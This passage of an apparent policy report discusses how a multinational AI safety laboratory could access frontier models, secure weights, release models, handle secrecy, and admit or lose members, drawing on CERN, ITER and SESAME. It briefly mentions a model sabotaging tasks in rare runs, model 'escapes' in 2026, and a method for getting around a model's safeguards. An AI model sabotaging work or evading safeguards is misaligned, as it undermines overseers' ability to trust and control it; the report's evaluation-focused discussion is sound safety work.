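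Neither method is fast enough for urgent tests. A developer that offers a model two weeks before release can't wait for the next round of proposals, so the director should reserve some of the computers for such cases.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a third method for CFG's European laboratory. A candidate programme director would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts, who would advise the management on whether to approve it. An approved programme would run for five to seven years, and its director could award grants and choose partners freely. This would give researchers time for ambitious work, but a small country without a programme director might have little access.

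### From ordinary queries to model weights

Structured access comes in degrees. The more an evaluator can see and do, the more a developer has to lose.

| What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Testing the product as customers use it | Very little |
| Queries with the safeguards off | Measuring what the underlying model can do | Misuse of an unprotected model |
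| Extra training, and a view of the model's reasoning | Bringing out skills that the model doesn't normally show | Clues that help others imitate the model |
| The model's internal activity, over a secure connection | Tracing how the model arrives at an answer | Leaks about its design |
| A copy of the weights | Almost any experiment, without the developer watching | Loss of the model |

Ordinary queries aren't enough to evaluate a model fully, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 could measure how well the safeguards work, but would learn much less about what an attacker could do after getting around them.

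Queries are also a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model sabotages its task once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who runs it 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this. She needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Access to the model's internal activity might let her find the cause sooner, though interpretability methods are not yet reliable.

Chatham House says a safety laboratory would also need training data and design documents. An evaluator could, for example, check whether the training data included the questions used to test a model.

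Secure remote access to a model's internals seems to be the best compromise for most safety research, because researchers can study the model while the developer keeps the weights. But the developer can watch the experiments and learn which tests its next model has to pass, so the contract should forbid it from recording the experiments.

Without such agreements, a laboratory that trained no frontier models would have to study models that anyone can download. If these are three to six months behind the newest models, the newest can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.8 times as long, at the rate of progress Anthropic estimates. The laboratory could still develop methods on the older models, but it couldn't check that those methods worked on the models people were worried about. Company publications would only partly help because, as Chatham House notes, outsiders learn of a company's findings later than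 the company does.

### How Britain lost early access and regained it

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the same kind of access. It tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements, and by October 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

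By then the US government had already used export controls against both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again before Fable 5 returned to users worldwide after about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

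In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. As far as has been reported, this was a request and not a legal order, although Anthropic had seen in June that an order could follow quickly.

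It is unclear how much access AISI lost. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. In the same letter he said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a block on all testing bodies outside the United States, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. There is firm evidence only of one withheld model and a request to withhold others.

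Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name them all. He said that retaining early access had taken weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including talks at a royal gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

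This episode is a bad sign for a shared safety laboratory, because one with twenty members would probably include some governments the United States trusts less than it trusts Britain.

Twenty governments together have a much larger market than Britain, and they could require companies to submit a model to the laboratory before selling it in any member country. Chatham House points to aerospace, where companies must share safety information. But such a law wouldn't have given the laboratory access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model outside the United States.

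The laboratory could also ask for copies of the weights, so that its experiments could continue if a developer cut off its access. Few developers would agree, and an export-control order might forbid the laboratory from using the copies too. A more realistic precaution is to sign agreements with developers in several countries and keep open models running. If one government blocked access to its companies' models, the researchers would still have models to study, though perhaps not the most dangerous ones.

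### Vetting people from twenty countries

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The National Law Review describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and warns that the controls can also cover foreign employees and contractors, as well as software that sends requests to the model automatically. A European laboratory running automated tests on Fable 5 would have had to stop them that evening, regardless of its security.

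Any developer's government will regard most of a shared laboratory's staff as foreign. If the laboratory excluded people by nationality, some members would be funding facilities their own scientists couldn't enter. It would be fairer to negotiate one export licence for the whole laboratory before the first model arrived, covering staff from every member state who had passed the same personal checks. The developer's government could still revoke the licence, but it would have to withdraw a commitment made to all the members.

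Governments normally carry out personal checks on their own citizens, but a government that wanted to steal a model would clear its own spy. The laboratory therefore needs its own vetting staff, or a rule that a second member state must check anyone who will handle weights. Juijn and colleagues also want occasional integrity tests for employees and a programme to detect insiders who might leak secrets. These measures continue after hiring, when a foreign intelligence service is most likely to approach someone.

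### Two security tiers

Juijn and colleagues propose dividing the European laboratory into a lower tier for open research and an upper tier for sensitive work. They define the tiers with a scale of security levels (SL) that RAND drew up for AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | $10,000 |
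| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | The best cyber organisations, in most of their standard operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The same organisations, in most of their top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Most research would take place in the lower tier, at SL1 or SL2. It would include interpretability and practical applications, and private companies could take part. The upper tier, at SL3 or SL4, would hold some defensive programmes, such as automated cybersecurity, and models whose capabilities exceed a danger threshold. A government that wanted upper-tier results would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, since a thief could otherwise steal the results from a ministry.

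In the follow-up by Petropoulos and colleagues, management would assign each programme to a tier after its three-month trial. Lower-tier programmes could spread across universities in many countries. Upper-tier programmes would almost always need an in-house team at a secure site, with very few outside partners. Outsiders' access to the laboratory would depend on their security clearance and how much the members trusted them.

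These security levels look too low for the most valuable models. Juijn and colleagues expect attacks costing up to 10 million dollars, yet their immediate priority for the weights is SL3, which is meant to stop attacks costing about 1 million. If a leading training run costs 1.1 billion dollars, a state that could steal the weights for 100 million would save a billion, and SL4 isn't designed to stop an attack on that scale. Juijn and colleagues accept that the upper tier may later have to rise to SL5, or that the laboratory may need a third tier above it. A laboratory that held frontier weights when it opened would need that protection immediately.

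Nobody knows whether a new model exceeds a threshold until somebody has tested it, and after the escapes of 2026 it would be reckless to run those tests in the open tier. New models should therefore start in the upper tier and move down only if the tests show that they are safe enough.

### Is a multinational laboratory harder to secure?

Chatham House reports that researchers worry a central institution with access to many companies' models could endanger all of them. A multinational institution seems riskier still, because its staff have ties to many governments, its members may disagree about who is an enemy, and a thief would find several companies' work in one place.

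Dividing access into tiers addresses part of this problem. Suppose that each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them each year, independently of the others. If all 3,000 employees in CFG's plan had access, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent a year. If only 100 had access, it would be about 1 per cent. Even if foreign ties doubled the risk per person, the chance with 100 people would be only about 2 per cent. On these invented figures, the number of people in the upper tier affects the risk far more than their foreign ties do.

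The calculation understates the risk in one respect. Spies concentrate on the people who have access, so each of the 100 would face more pressure than an average employee. Tiers also do not stop a member government from receiving upper-tier results legitimately and then passing them to its own companies.

AI companies also employ many foreigners, which is why the June order affected Anthropic's own staff, so they already carry some of the same risk. A shared laboratory would add to that risk, but probably not by much, if it kept its upper tier small and left most weights on the developers' servers. It would add much more if it collected copies of every company's best model.

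### Three ways to release a model

A laboratory that trains its own models has to decide who may use them. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest three stages of access, depending on how dangerous the models have become.

- At first the laboratory publishes the weights, so that small companies and researchers can build on them for free.
- When models become too risky for that, for example because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen, it licenses the weights to qualified companies. The companies pay towards its programmes and sell products based on the models.
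- When models raise extreme security concerns, the weights stay inside. A new product team runs the models on the laboratory's own computers and customers send in their requests.

The board of expert advisers on scaling and deployment would propose major releases, and the members' representatives would approve them. This makes sense because publication is permanent. If the laboratory published a model and then found that the model could plan attacks, the laboratory could apply a stricter rule only to later models.

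Licensing increases the risk of theft because every licensee has a copy of the weights. If the laboratory protects its weights at SL4 but ten companies hold them at SL2, a thief needs about 10,000 dollars to steal them rather than 10 million. The licence should therefore require the laboratory's security level, although that would exclude most of the small companies that open release was meant to help.

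If the laboratory serves its models directly, it can keep the weights in one place and cut off customers who misuse them. Petropoulos and colleagues think revenue from selling access might exceed the cost of the research programmes, and they suggest sharing the surplus among the members. Sharing it would give the members a financial reason to call a model too dangerous to publish, or to keep selling access to one they ought to switch off. Outside experts should therefore judge the danger before anyone discusses what to charge for access.

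### What the laboratory may keep secret

CERN's founders set a simpler rule in its convention, under which the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Openness reassured governments that no member was using the laboratory to prepare weapons. It also carried little security risk, because findings such as the mass of a particle can't be used to attack a power station.

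The results of AI safety research can be dangerous to publish. Suppose researchers find a series of requests that gets a model to write working attack software. If they publish the requests, criminals can use them the same day, but if they publish nothing, other developers may not learn that their own models have the same weakness.

Juijn and colleagues want the upper tier to include a unit that would collect and assess reports of AI threats, warn the governments concerned and coordinate the disclosure of dangerous capabilities. Security researchers do something similar when they find a flaw in a program, often giving its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. The unit would be independent of regulators, so that companies wouldn't be afraid to report their own failures.

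A fixed delay works less well for AI than for ordinary software. A developer may not find a way to remove a dangerous capability within 90 days, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't update copies others have downloaded. Some findings would have to stay secret much longer.

But secrecy can also hide weak evidence. The June order apparently concerned a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. According to The National Law Review, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders could not tell who was right. A shared laboratory with an upper tier could have tested the method in confidence and published a conclusion about its severity without revealing how to carry it out.

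A shared AI safety laboratory could keep part of CERN's duty to publish. It could always describe its test methods in general terms, name the models it had tested and report the level of danger it had found. It would withhold only the details someone would need to repeat an attack, and would give written reasons and a date for reviewing the decision. Petropoulos and colleagues would also treat secrecy as an exception. In their plan, hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme. They also want protection for whistleblowers, which matters because the people who know that a secret is unjustified are usually bound to keep it.

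The ban on military work would be harder to keep. Testing whether a model can break into a power grid is safety research, but the results would also interest an army. Juijn and colleagues list AI for intelligence gathering among the defensive programmes that might belong in the upper tier. ITER's parties promised to use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes, but such a promise is hard to check once the knowledge has spread. An AI convention could instead bar armed forces from commissioning research and forbid the laboratory to give any member's military a result before the other members receive it. These rules would prevent any member from gaining an early advantage, but members could still misuse what they learned.

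### Who owns an invention

Researchers at a shared laboratory use tools that others brought with them (background property, in legal terms) and invent new ones (foreground property). Under the ITER agreement, each party owns what its own people invent but must license it free of charge to the other parties for publicly funded fusion research. The ITER organisation owns what its staff invent. All the parties can therefore use the results in research without agreeing on a single owner.

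A safety laboratory could adopt the same rule and also license methods that reduce danger free of charge to everyone, including companies in non-member countries. Ho and colleagues favour publishing such results anyway. If the laboratory wants patents on other inventions, it must file for them before publishing, because European law normally bars patents on anything already public. Filing should delay a paper by weeks at most, and the director should be able to skip it when a result is urgent.

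Foreground is harder to define when the background is an AI model. A researcher who asks a company's model a million questions can train a new model on the answers, and the new model may acquire many of the old one's abilities. It would be her invention, but also a partial copy of the company's property. Developers will want a ban on such training before they allow large experiments. The laboratory should accept the ban for models that anyone intends to use or sell, but keep the right to train small models on the answers for research, since imitating a model is one way to study it. It would then have to guard those small models as carefully as the original and delete them when the contract ended.

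## How states and companies join

A shared AI laboratory would reserve many privileges, such as votes and access to restricted models, for its members. If it does useful work, other governments will ask to join, and companies may too. Slovenia recently completed CERN's long admission procedure for states.

### How Slovenia joined CERN

A state that wants to join CERN writes to the president of its council, who must inform the members at least three months before the council discusses the request. CERN's convention requires every member state to agree to the admission.

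In 2010 CERN's council opened membership to countries outside Europe and introduced a compulsory trial period. A task force first examines whether the applicant qualifies. *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) lists the criteria: a solid base in particle physics, sufficiently developed industry, a government willing to support basic research, a long-term commitment to the field, and benefits for both sides. An applicant that passes spends the trial period, which lasts at least two years, as an associate member. During that time it pays less than a full member and has no vote. Other countries, such as India and Pakistan, are associate members without being on the way to full membership.

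| | Yearly payment | Council | Jobs and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Full share, based on national income | One vote | Full access |
| Associate on the way to membership | At least 25% of a full share at first, then rising; minimum 1 million Swiss francs | Attends all but closed sessions, no vote | Fixed-term jobs, permanent ones in exceptional cases; limited contracts |
| Regular associate | At least 10% of a full share; minimum 1 million francs | Attends all but closed sessions, no vote | Fixed-term jobs; limited contracts |

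Sixteen years passed between Slovenia's first letter to CERN and the vote on its admission. Most of the dates below come from CERN's *Council Resolution for the Admission of the Republic of Slovenia* (2024).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | Slovenia writes to CERN to ask for membership |
| September 2009 | It submits its application file |
| December 2010 | After a task force reports, the council decides that Slovenia meets the criteria |
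| December 2016 | The council grants associate status, and both sides sign an agreement |
| July 2017 | The agreement enters into force |
| December 2023 | The council sets up a second task force |
| September 2024 | The task force confirms that Slovenia has met its obligations and still qualifies |
| December 2024 | The council takes up the resolution to admit Slovenia, which needs unanimity |
| June 2025 | CERN welcomes Slovenia as its 25th member |

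New members also pay towards the machines that earlier members bought. Slovenia's entry fee at CERN was 4.147 million francs, or 1.25 times the yearly contribution of a full member with its income. It agreed to pay 80 per cent in cash and the rest by helping to renovate the software that controls CERN's accelerators. If it doesn't finish that work within two years, it has to pay the remainder in cash. The same condition would also suit an AI laboratory that accepts computing time or software as payment.

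The trial period is relatively expensive for small countries. Slovenia's full yearly contribution is about 3.3 million francs. A quarter of that is 0.8 million, which is below the 1 million minimum, so an associate of Slovenia's size would pay at least 30 per cent of the full contribution without getting a vote.

Other applicants have been faster. Estonia became an associate in 2021, three years into its application, and a full member in August 2024, according to Research Professional News' *Estonia becomes Cern's 24th member state* (2024). Cyprus, however, has been an associate since 2016. In 2019 a council working group discussed setting deadlines for associates to become full members, according to the agenda in CERN's *Council WG Review Geographical Enlargement Policy* (2019).

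Even the six years Estonia took to join CERN would be too long for an AI laboratory. A trial period might also test the wrong thing. CERN's trial period shows whether a country pays on time and has enough physicists to use the machines. An AI laboratory would mainly need to know whether a government can keep secrets, and an associate can't demonstrate that if it never receives any. Inspectors could instead check security at the ministries and institutes that would receive restricted results, and the laboratory could then release those results in stages.

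### ITER's accession clause

The ITER agreement has a shorter accession clause (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). Any state or international organisation may apply to the director-general, who informs the members at least six months before the council decides. The council must approve each applicant unanimously and sets the conditions for its accession. The clause includes no membership criteria or trial period.

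ITER's members have complete freedom to bargain with an applicant, but the applicant can't tell in advance what they will ask for. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* lists only the seven original parties. They had already divided the construction work among themselves, so a newcomer would have had to negotiate for a part of the machine that another party was expecting to build. An AI laboratory could admit a new member more easily, since the newcomer could pay for extra computers.

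### A small group or an open door

A few governments with similar laws and existing intelligence ties could found a laboratory quickly and agree on security rules before anyone else had a say. But other countries might distrust its findings, and it would have less money. Open membership would bring in more money and trust, but negotiations would be slower and the risk of a member leaking what it learns would be greater. Ho and colleagues propose starting with a small group and widening the membership later, which is sensible as long as the founders don't keep postponing the expansion.

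Allowing late entry also gives countries a reason to wait. If a safety laboratory cost 600 million euros a year, split equally among ten members, and copied Slovenia's terms, a newcomer due to pay 60 million a year would owe an entry fee of 75 million. A country that stayed out for two years would save 120 million and then pay 75 million, leaving it 45 million better off than a founder. Any wait longer than fifteen months would save money. Charging newcomers for all past spending would remove this incentive, but many of the chips they were paying for would be nearly worn out. Founders might therefore prefer to reward early members in other ways, such as giving them a say over later admissions.

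They also have to choose between political and technical criteria. Political criteria, such as democracy and the rule of law, exclude governments that seem likely to misuse AI. Technical criteria cover a country's ability to pay, protect restricted results and contribute researchers. CERN's published criteria are technical, and its history is consistent with them. Yugoslavia was a founding member under communist rule, and Spain joined in 1961 under Franco's dictatorship.

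A strict democratic test would exclude several governments that signed the September Call, including those of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. It would also be hard to apply fairly after admission, because a member could stop being democratic. But a purely technical test could admit a government that protects the laboratory's secrets from theft but shares them with its own secret police. The laboratory could reasonably open its non-sensitive research to any country that passed the technical test, and also consider the country's political system before sharing anything dangerous.

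### CFG's plan for admission

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the founders of their European laboratory be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA), plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are centres of AI research, the UK and Canada have AI safety institutes, and all three countries could contribute substantial money. Petropoulos and colleagues also hope that the laboratory would repair relations between the UK and the EU after Brexit.

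Full members would have votes and access to models in the upper security tier. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would have to pay, though full members would pay much more. Rules on democracy, human rights and the rule of law could apply to both, with stricter standards for full members.

Each applicant would have a "champion", an existing member that acts as its main contact. This idea comes from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact. The applicant could settle most questions with its champion before all the members voted. But the champion would probably be a friendly country with its own reasons for wanting the applicant in, so a separate task force should examine the application, as at CERN.

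Changes to the expansion policy could need the same double majority as other strategic decisions: a supermajority of all full members and a supermajority of the founders. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold. If all 27 EU countries, the three other EEA countries and the three outsiders took part, there would be 33 founders, and a two-thirds threshold would require 22 of them to agree. If nine more full members joined later, a proposal would also need 28 of the 42 votes overall. A proposal backed by all nine newcomers and 19 founders would reach 28 votes but still fail, because it would be three founders short.

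A permanent founders' majority would reward countries for joining early, but it would also give the founders a lasting reason to resist newcomers who might want equal rights. If the majority expired after, say, ten years, it would still reward early members while causing less resentment.

Petropoulos and colleagues expect the founders from outside the EU to show that the admission criteria work and to encourage others to apply. Their membership would be weak evidence that the criteria work, because founders help write them and nobody has to vote on whether founders qualify. The criteria would first be properly tested when some members opposed an applicant.

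### SESAME, where rivals share a machine

SESAME is a synchrotron near Amman in Jordan. Electrons in its ring-shaped accelerator give off intense light that is used to study materials. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye. Iran doesn't recognise Israel, and Türkiye has no diplomatic relations with Cyprus, as Middle East Eye reported when SESAME opened in 2017.

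The idea grew out of a 1995 meeting in Dahab, Egypt, where Egyptian and Israeli officials declared their support for scientific cooperation. Germany then offered parts of an old synchrotron in Berlin. Jordan beat five other countries in a competition to host the laboratory, and provided the land and the money for a building.

SESAME's admission rules avoid several sources of conflict. Its *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications* place it under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, and name 24 potential founding members and observers, including Iran, Israel, the Palestinians and the United States. Any of these could join by notifying UNESCO's director-general, so Iran and Israel never had to vote on each other's admission. Other applicants need a two-thirds majority of the council, where UNESCO and each member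 have one vote each. If all nine vote, six votes are enough, so no government can block an applicant alone.

SESAME may not do secret research and must eventually make its results public, so members have little to steal from one another. An Iranian and then an Israeli have served as vice-president of its council, and visiting scientists from hostile countries have stayed in the same guest house.

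Outside politics have still affected the laboratory. Two Iranian scientists who worked on the project were assassinated before it opened, and an Israeli minister stayed away from the opening ceremony because of a dispute with Jordan. Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, had planned a visit for 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel. He cancelled it, and a year later he doubted he could persuade his students to go. Horizons also approached nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt for *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024), but none would speak publicly.

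Money has been a more persistent problem. Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each pledged 5 million dollars in 2012, but Iran has not been able to pay (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025, *SESAME*). The EU and Italy provided some of the funding, and European institutes donated much of the equipment. Pakistan has indicated that it is inclined to leave. Serdar Altın, a Turkish physicist who uses SESAME, told Horizons that funding, not political tension, was the main problem for science in the region.

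SESAME nevertheless works as a laboratory. Its users had published 133 papers by March 2025, and ESRF (2026) still listed all eight members in May 2026, when it hosted a council meeting in Grenoble. The evidence that SESAME promotes peace is much weaker. Gorfman calls it "just a drop in the ocean" and says he already meets Iranian colleagues at laboratories in Europe.

### Should the United States and China both join?

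The best reason to admit both the United States and China is that they have most of the leading developers. If a laboratory finds a better way to contain dangerous models, the method will do little good unless companies in both countries use it. Those companies might trust it more if their own scientists had helped test it. Joint work would also give each government some idea of what the other's experts consider dangerous.

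The United States and China already take part in some of the same research organisations. Both are parties to ITER, members of Halden's successor project on human factors, and observers at SESAME. At CERN, the United States is an observer, while China has only a cooperation agreement, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Observers may speak in the council but not vote, and CERN now reserves the status for countries that contribute substantially to a major project. For the upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, that means at least 25 million francs (Tsesmelis, 2019, *News from CERN International Relations*).

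None of these precedents covers an unreleased AI model. SESAME can admit states that are hostile to each other because none of its research is secret. The ITER agreement lets members withhold technology, since it doesn't require anyone to transfer equipment or knowledge contrary to national export controls. The United States would almost certainly insist on the same clause in an AI convention. It could then join the laboratory and vote on its programme while refusing to provide any models.

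If China joined, the other members might also lose access to American models. The US government asked developers to withhold new models even from Britain, so it is unlikely to allow such models in a building that Chinese officials have the right to inspect. China would have similar worries about its own models. If admission required unanimity, whichever of the two countries joined first could veto the other.

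Admitting only the United States would make access easier, but Beijing could then dismiss the laboratory's findings as American policy. The United States would also be a much larger contributor than any other member. Admitting only China would be worse, because the laboratory would probably lose access to American models and gain access only to the models that Chinese companies don't already publish.

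The founders could avoid this choice by borrowing two of SESAME's rules. They could name both countries in the convention as potential members of an open programme, and either could then join without a vote. The programme would study openly available models, develop tests and publish everything. Restricted models would stay in a separate programme with its own members and votes, as CERN's convention already allows for different experiments.

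Under this arrangement, American and Chinese scientists could not study each side's most advanced systems together, which is the work that would matter most. They could still agree on how to measure a dangerous capability. Their governments have only just begun a dialogue on AI, and shared measurements seem about as much as either would accept at present. It would help if the host country readily granted visas to both, since an open programme is of little use to researchers who can't enter the country.

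### What place for companies?

CERN and ITER do not admit companies as members, but Halden did, and its member power companies voted on safety research together with their regulators. An AI laboratory will need companies' models and knowledge, but it can get these without giving the companies votes.

A developer with voting membership could help decide whether the laboratory tested that developer's models or a competitor's. It could abstain from votes on its own models, but several developers might still protect one another, each hoping for the same favour later. Barring developers from all votes on testing would solve this, but it would leave them little to vote on in a safety laboratory, so they might as well join as advisers.

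Advisers from companies know where current models fail and which tests are out of date. They also have an interest in tests that their employers' models will pass, and may tell their employers about the next test. The laboratory should ask them about methods in general, publish their advice, and keep the test questions from them.

Petropoulos and colleagues expect data-centre companies to bring expertise and perhaps offer low long-term prices in exchange for government business. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computers, also develop AI models. A laboratory that ran its tests on a developer's computers would have to trust the developer not to watch. It would do better to own the machines or rent them from a company with no models of its own. It should also avoid long contracts that make it costly to change supplier.

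The conflict is most serious when a company pays for a research programme or lends it staff and data, as CFG's plan would allow. A drug company that pays for secure computers to design medicines is fairly harmless because, unlike an AI developer, it has no stake in whether an AI model passes a safety test. A developer's money should go into a common fund, with the members' representatives deciding how to spend it, and the laboratory should cap what any one company gives. If the cap were 5 per cent of an annual budget of 600 million euros, the laboratory would lose at most 30 million euros a year if an offended donor left.

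Companies also complicate the rules on nationality. A firm based in a member country may have foreign owners, or may do most of its business with a government that the members distrust. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the laboratory refuse such firms even if their home country were a full member. Businesses and universities from non-member countries could still join specific programmes under strict security rules. Judging each firm separately takes more work than checking where it is based, but it would identify foreign ownership in cases like AMD's purchase of the Finnish firm Silo.

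### More members, smaller votes

As CERN grew from 12 founding members to 25 members, each member's share of the votes fell from 8.3 per cent to 4 per cent. Eleven of the founders still belong. Together they can't win a simple majority, which takes 13 votes if everyone is present, but they can block decisions that need two-thirds of all members, which takes nine votes. When the council opened CERN to the rest of the world, it decided that European members would stay in the majority, according to CERN's *Broader horizons ahead*.

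If votes are weighted by financial contribution, a new member can cause existing members to lose their power to block decisions. In the hypothetical six-member laboratory, A and F together pay 380 million of the 1 billion euros, which lets them block a two-thirds decision. If a seventh member joins and contributes another 150 million, their share falls to 380/1,150, or 33.04 per cent, and they can no longer block such a decision on their own. A might therefore oppose the new member even if admitting it would cost A nothing.

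Adding members slows decisions most when every member has to agree. Suppose that each government has a 90 per cent chance of approving a text within a month, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve it within the month is 28 per cent with 12 members, but only 7 per cent with 25. A two-thirds vote doesn't have to wait for the slowest governments. Real delays also depend on how much the members disagree, so 25 similar countries might decide faster than 12 very different ones.

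CERN's convention requires every member's consent for amendments and admissions, so each new member can veto both. This does little harm at CERN, whose basic task has hardly changed since 1954, but an AI laboratory may have to rewrite its security rules every year or two. SESAME's members can amend their statutes by a three-quarters majority. That would be a better rule for an AI convention, with unanimity required only for changes that increase what a member has to pay.

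## How a member withdraws and what it still owes

A government may want to leave the laboratory because it keeps losing votes or can no longer spare the money. Helfer observes in *Terminating Treaties* that most treaties include an exit clause, so states usually discuss withdrawal while negotiating the treaty. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must give twelve months' notice.

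Many exit clauses bar members from withdrawing during the first years of the agreement, called the lock-in period. The notice period is the time between a member's announcement that it will withdraw and its departure. Residual liability is what a former member still owes.

### Five withdrawal clauses

The CERN convention, the European Space Agency (ESA) convention and the ITER agreement, which the European Commission published, all contain clauses on withdrawal. So does the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2023), the founding treaty of an organisation (SKAO) that is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the agreement behind the International Space Station.

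| Treaty | Lock-in period | When withdrawal takes effect | What the leaver owes | Equipment and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 7 years (Art. XII) | End of the financial year after the year of notice (Art. XII) | No general rule; a minimum period in a programme may apply (Art. III(4)) | No rule on equipment; results are public (Art. II(1)) |
| ITER | 10 years; the host party may never leave (Art. 26(1)) | End of the financial year after the year of notice (Art. 26(4)) | Its full share of construction, plus its share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation (Art. 26(2)) | Licences already granted continue (Annex I, Art. 9.2) |
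| ESA | 6 years (Art. XXIV(1)) | End of the financial year after the year of notice (Art. XXIV(1)) | Its share of bills from contracts under budgets up to the year of notice; compensation for property lost on its territory (Art. XXIV(1)–(2)) | Keeps the rights it has acquired (Art. XXIV(4)) |
| SKAO | 10 years (Art. 16(1)) | 12 months after notice, if it has met its obligations (Art. 16(2)) | Obligations that existed on the day of notice, unless the council waives them (Art. 16(1)–(2)) | No claim on assets or past payments (Art. 16(3)) |
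| Space Station | None (Art. 28(1)) | At least one year after notice (Art. 28(1)) | Whatever the partners negotiate (Art. 28(2)) | Owns the parts it supplied (Art. 6(1)); must go on protecting technical data it received (Art. 19(6)) |

Each lock-in runs from the day the treaty entered into force, regardless of when a member joined. CERN's ended in September 1961 and ITER's in October 2017. SKAO's convention entered into force on 15 January 2021, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Depositary Status List*, so its lock-in will end in January 2031. A state that joined CERN today could therefore give notice immediately. An AI convention could prevent this by counting the lock-in from each member's accession, which none of the five withdrawal articles does.

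At CERN, ITER and ESA, the notice period depends on when in the year a member gives notice. A member that does so on 31 December leaves twelve months later, while one that waits until 1 January must stay almost two years.

ITER's rule on debts is the strictest. A party that left now would still owe everything it had promised for construction, and since members contribute mostly in kind, it would have to keep delivering parts. Only a party that leaves during operation must help pay for decommissioning. That makes sense because a reactor that has never run is much cheaper to take apart, but it gives a member that is unsure about staying a reason to leave just before operation begins.

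What a departing member owes ESA depends on "contract authority", which is permission to sign contracts with payments due in later years. If ESA signs a five-year satellite contract and a member gives notice in the same year, the member still owes its share of the later payments. It owes nothing towards a contract under a budget adopted after the year of notice. ESA and the departing member can also agree on further obligations.

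SKAO's withdrawal clause is less clear. A member must meet its obligations before it can leave, but the treaty doesn't specify whether these include all future payments in the funding schedule it has accepted or only payments already due. For a member halfway through a ten-year schedule, the difference could be half its total contribution.

The Space Station partners couldn't work out a debt in this way because each of them owns the modules it supplied. Canada built the station's robotic arm, which the other partners depend on, so the agreement requires Canada, if it leaves, to give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep the Canadian equipment working. The two governments would then negotiate compensation for what Canada transferred. If any other partner leaves, the agreement only requires the partners to try to agree on terms before the exit takes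 effect. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency announced that his country would leave after 2024, but Russia didn't give formal notice and later agreed to stay until 2028.

### How Spain left CERN and came back

Spain joined CERN on 1 January 1961 according to CERN's *Spain joins*, though slides from the physics meeting IMFP2023 date its membership from June 1962. It paid about 3 million of CERN's 70 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.21 per cent. In December 1963 the council agreed to reduce Spain's contribution.

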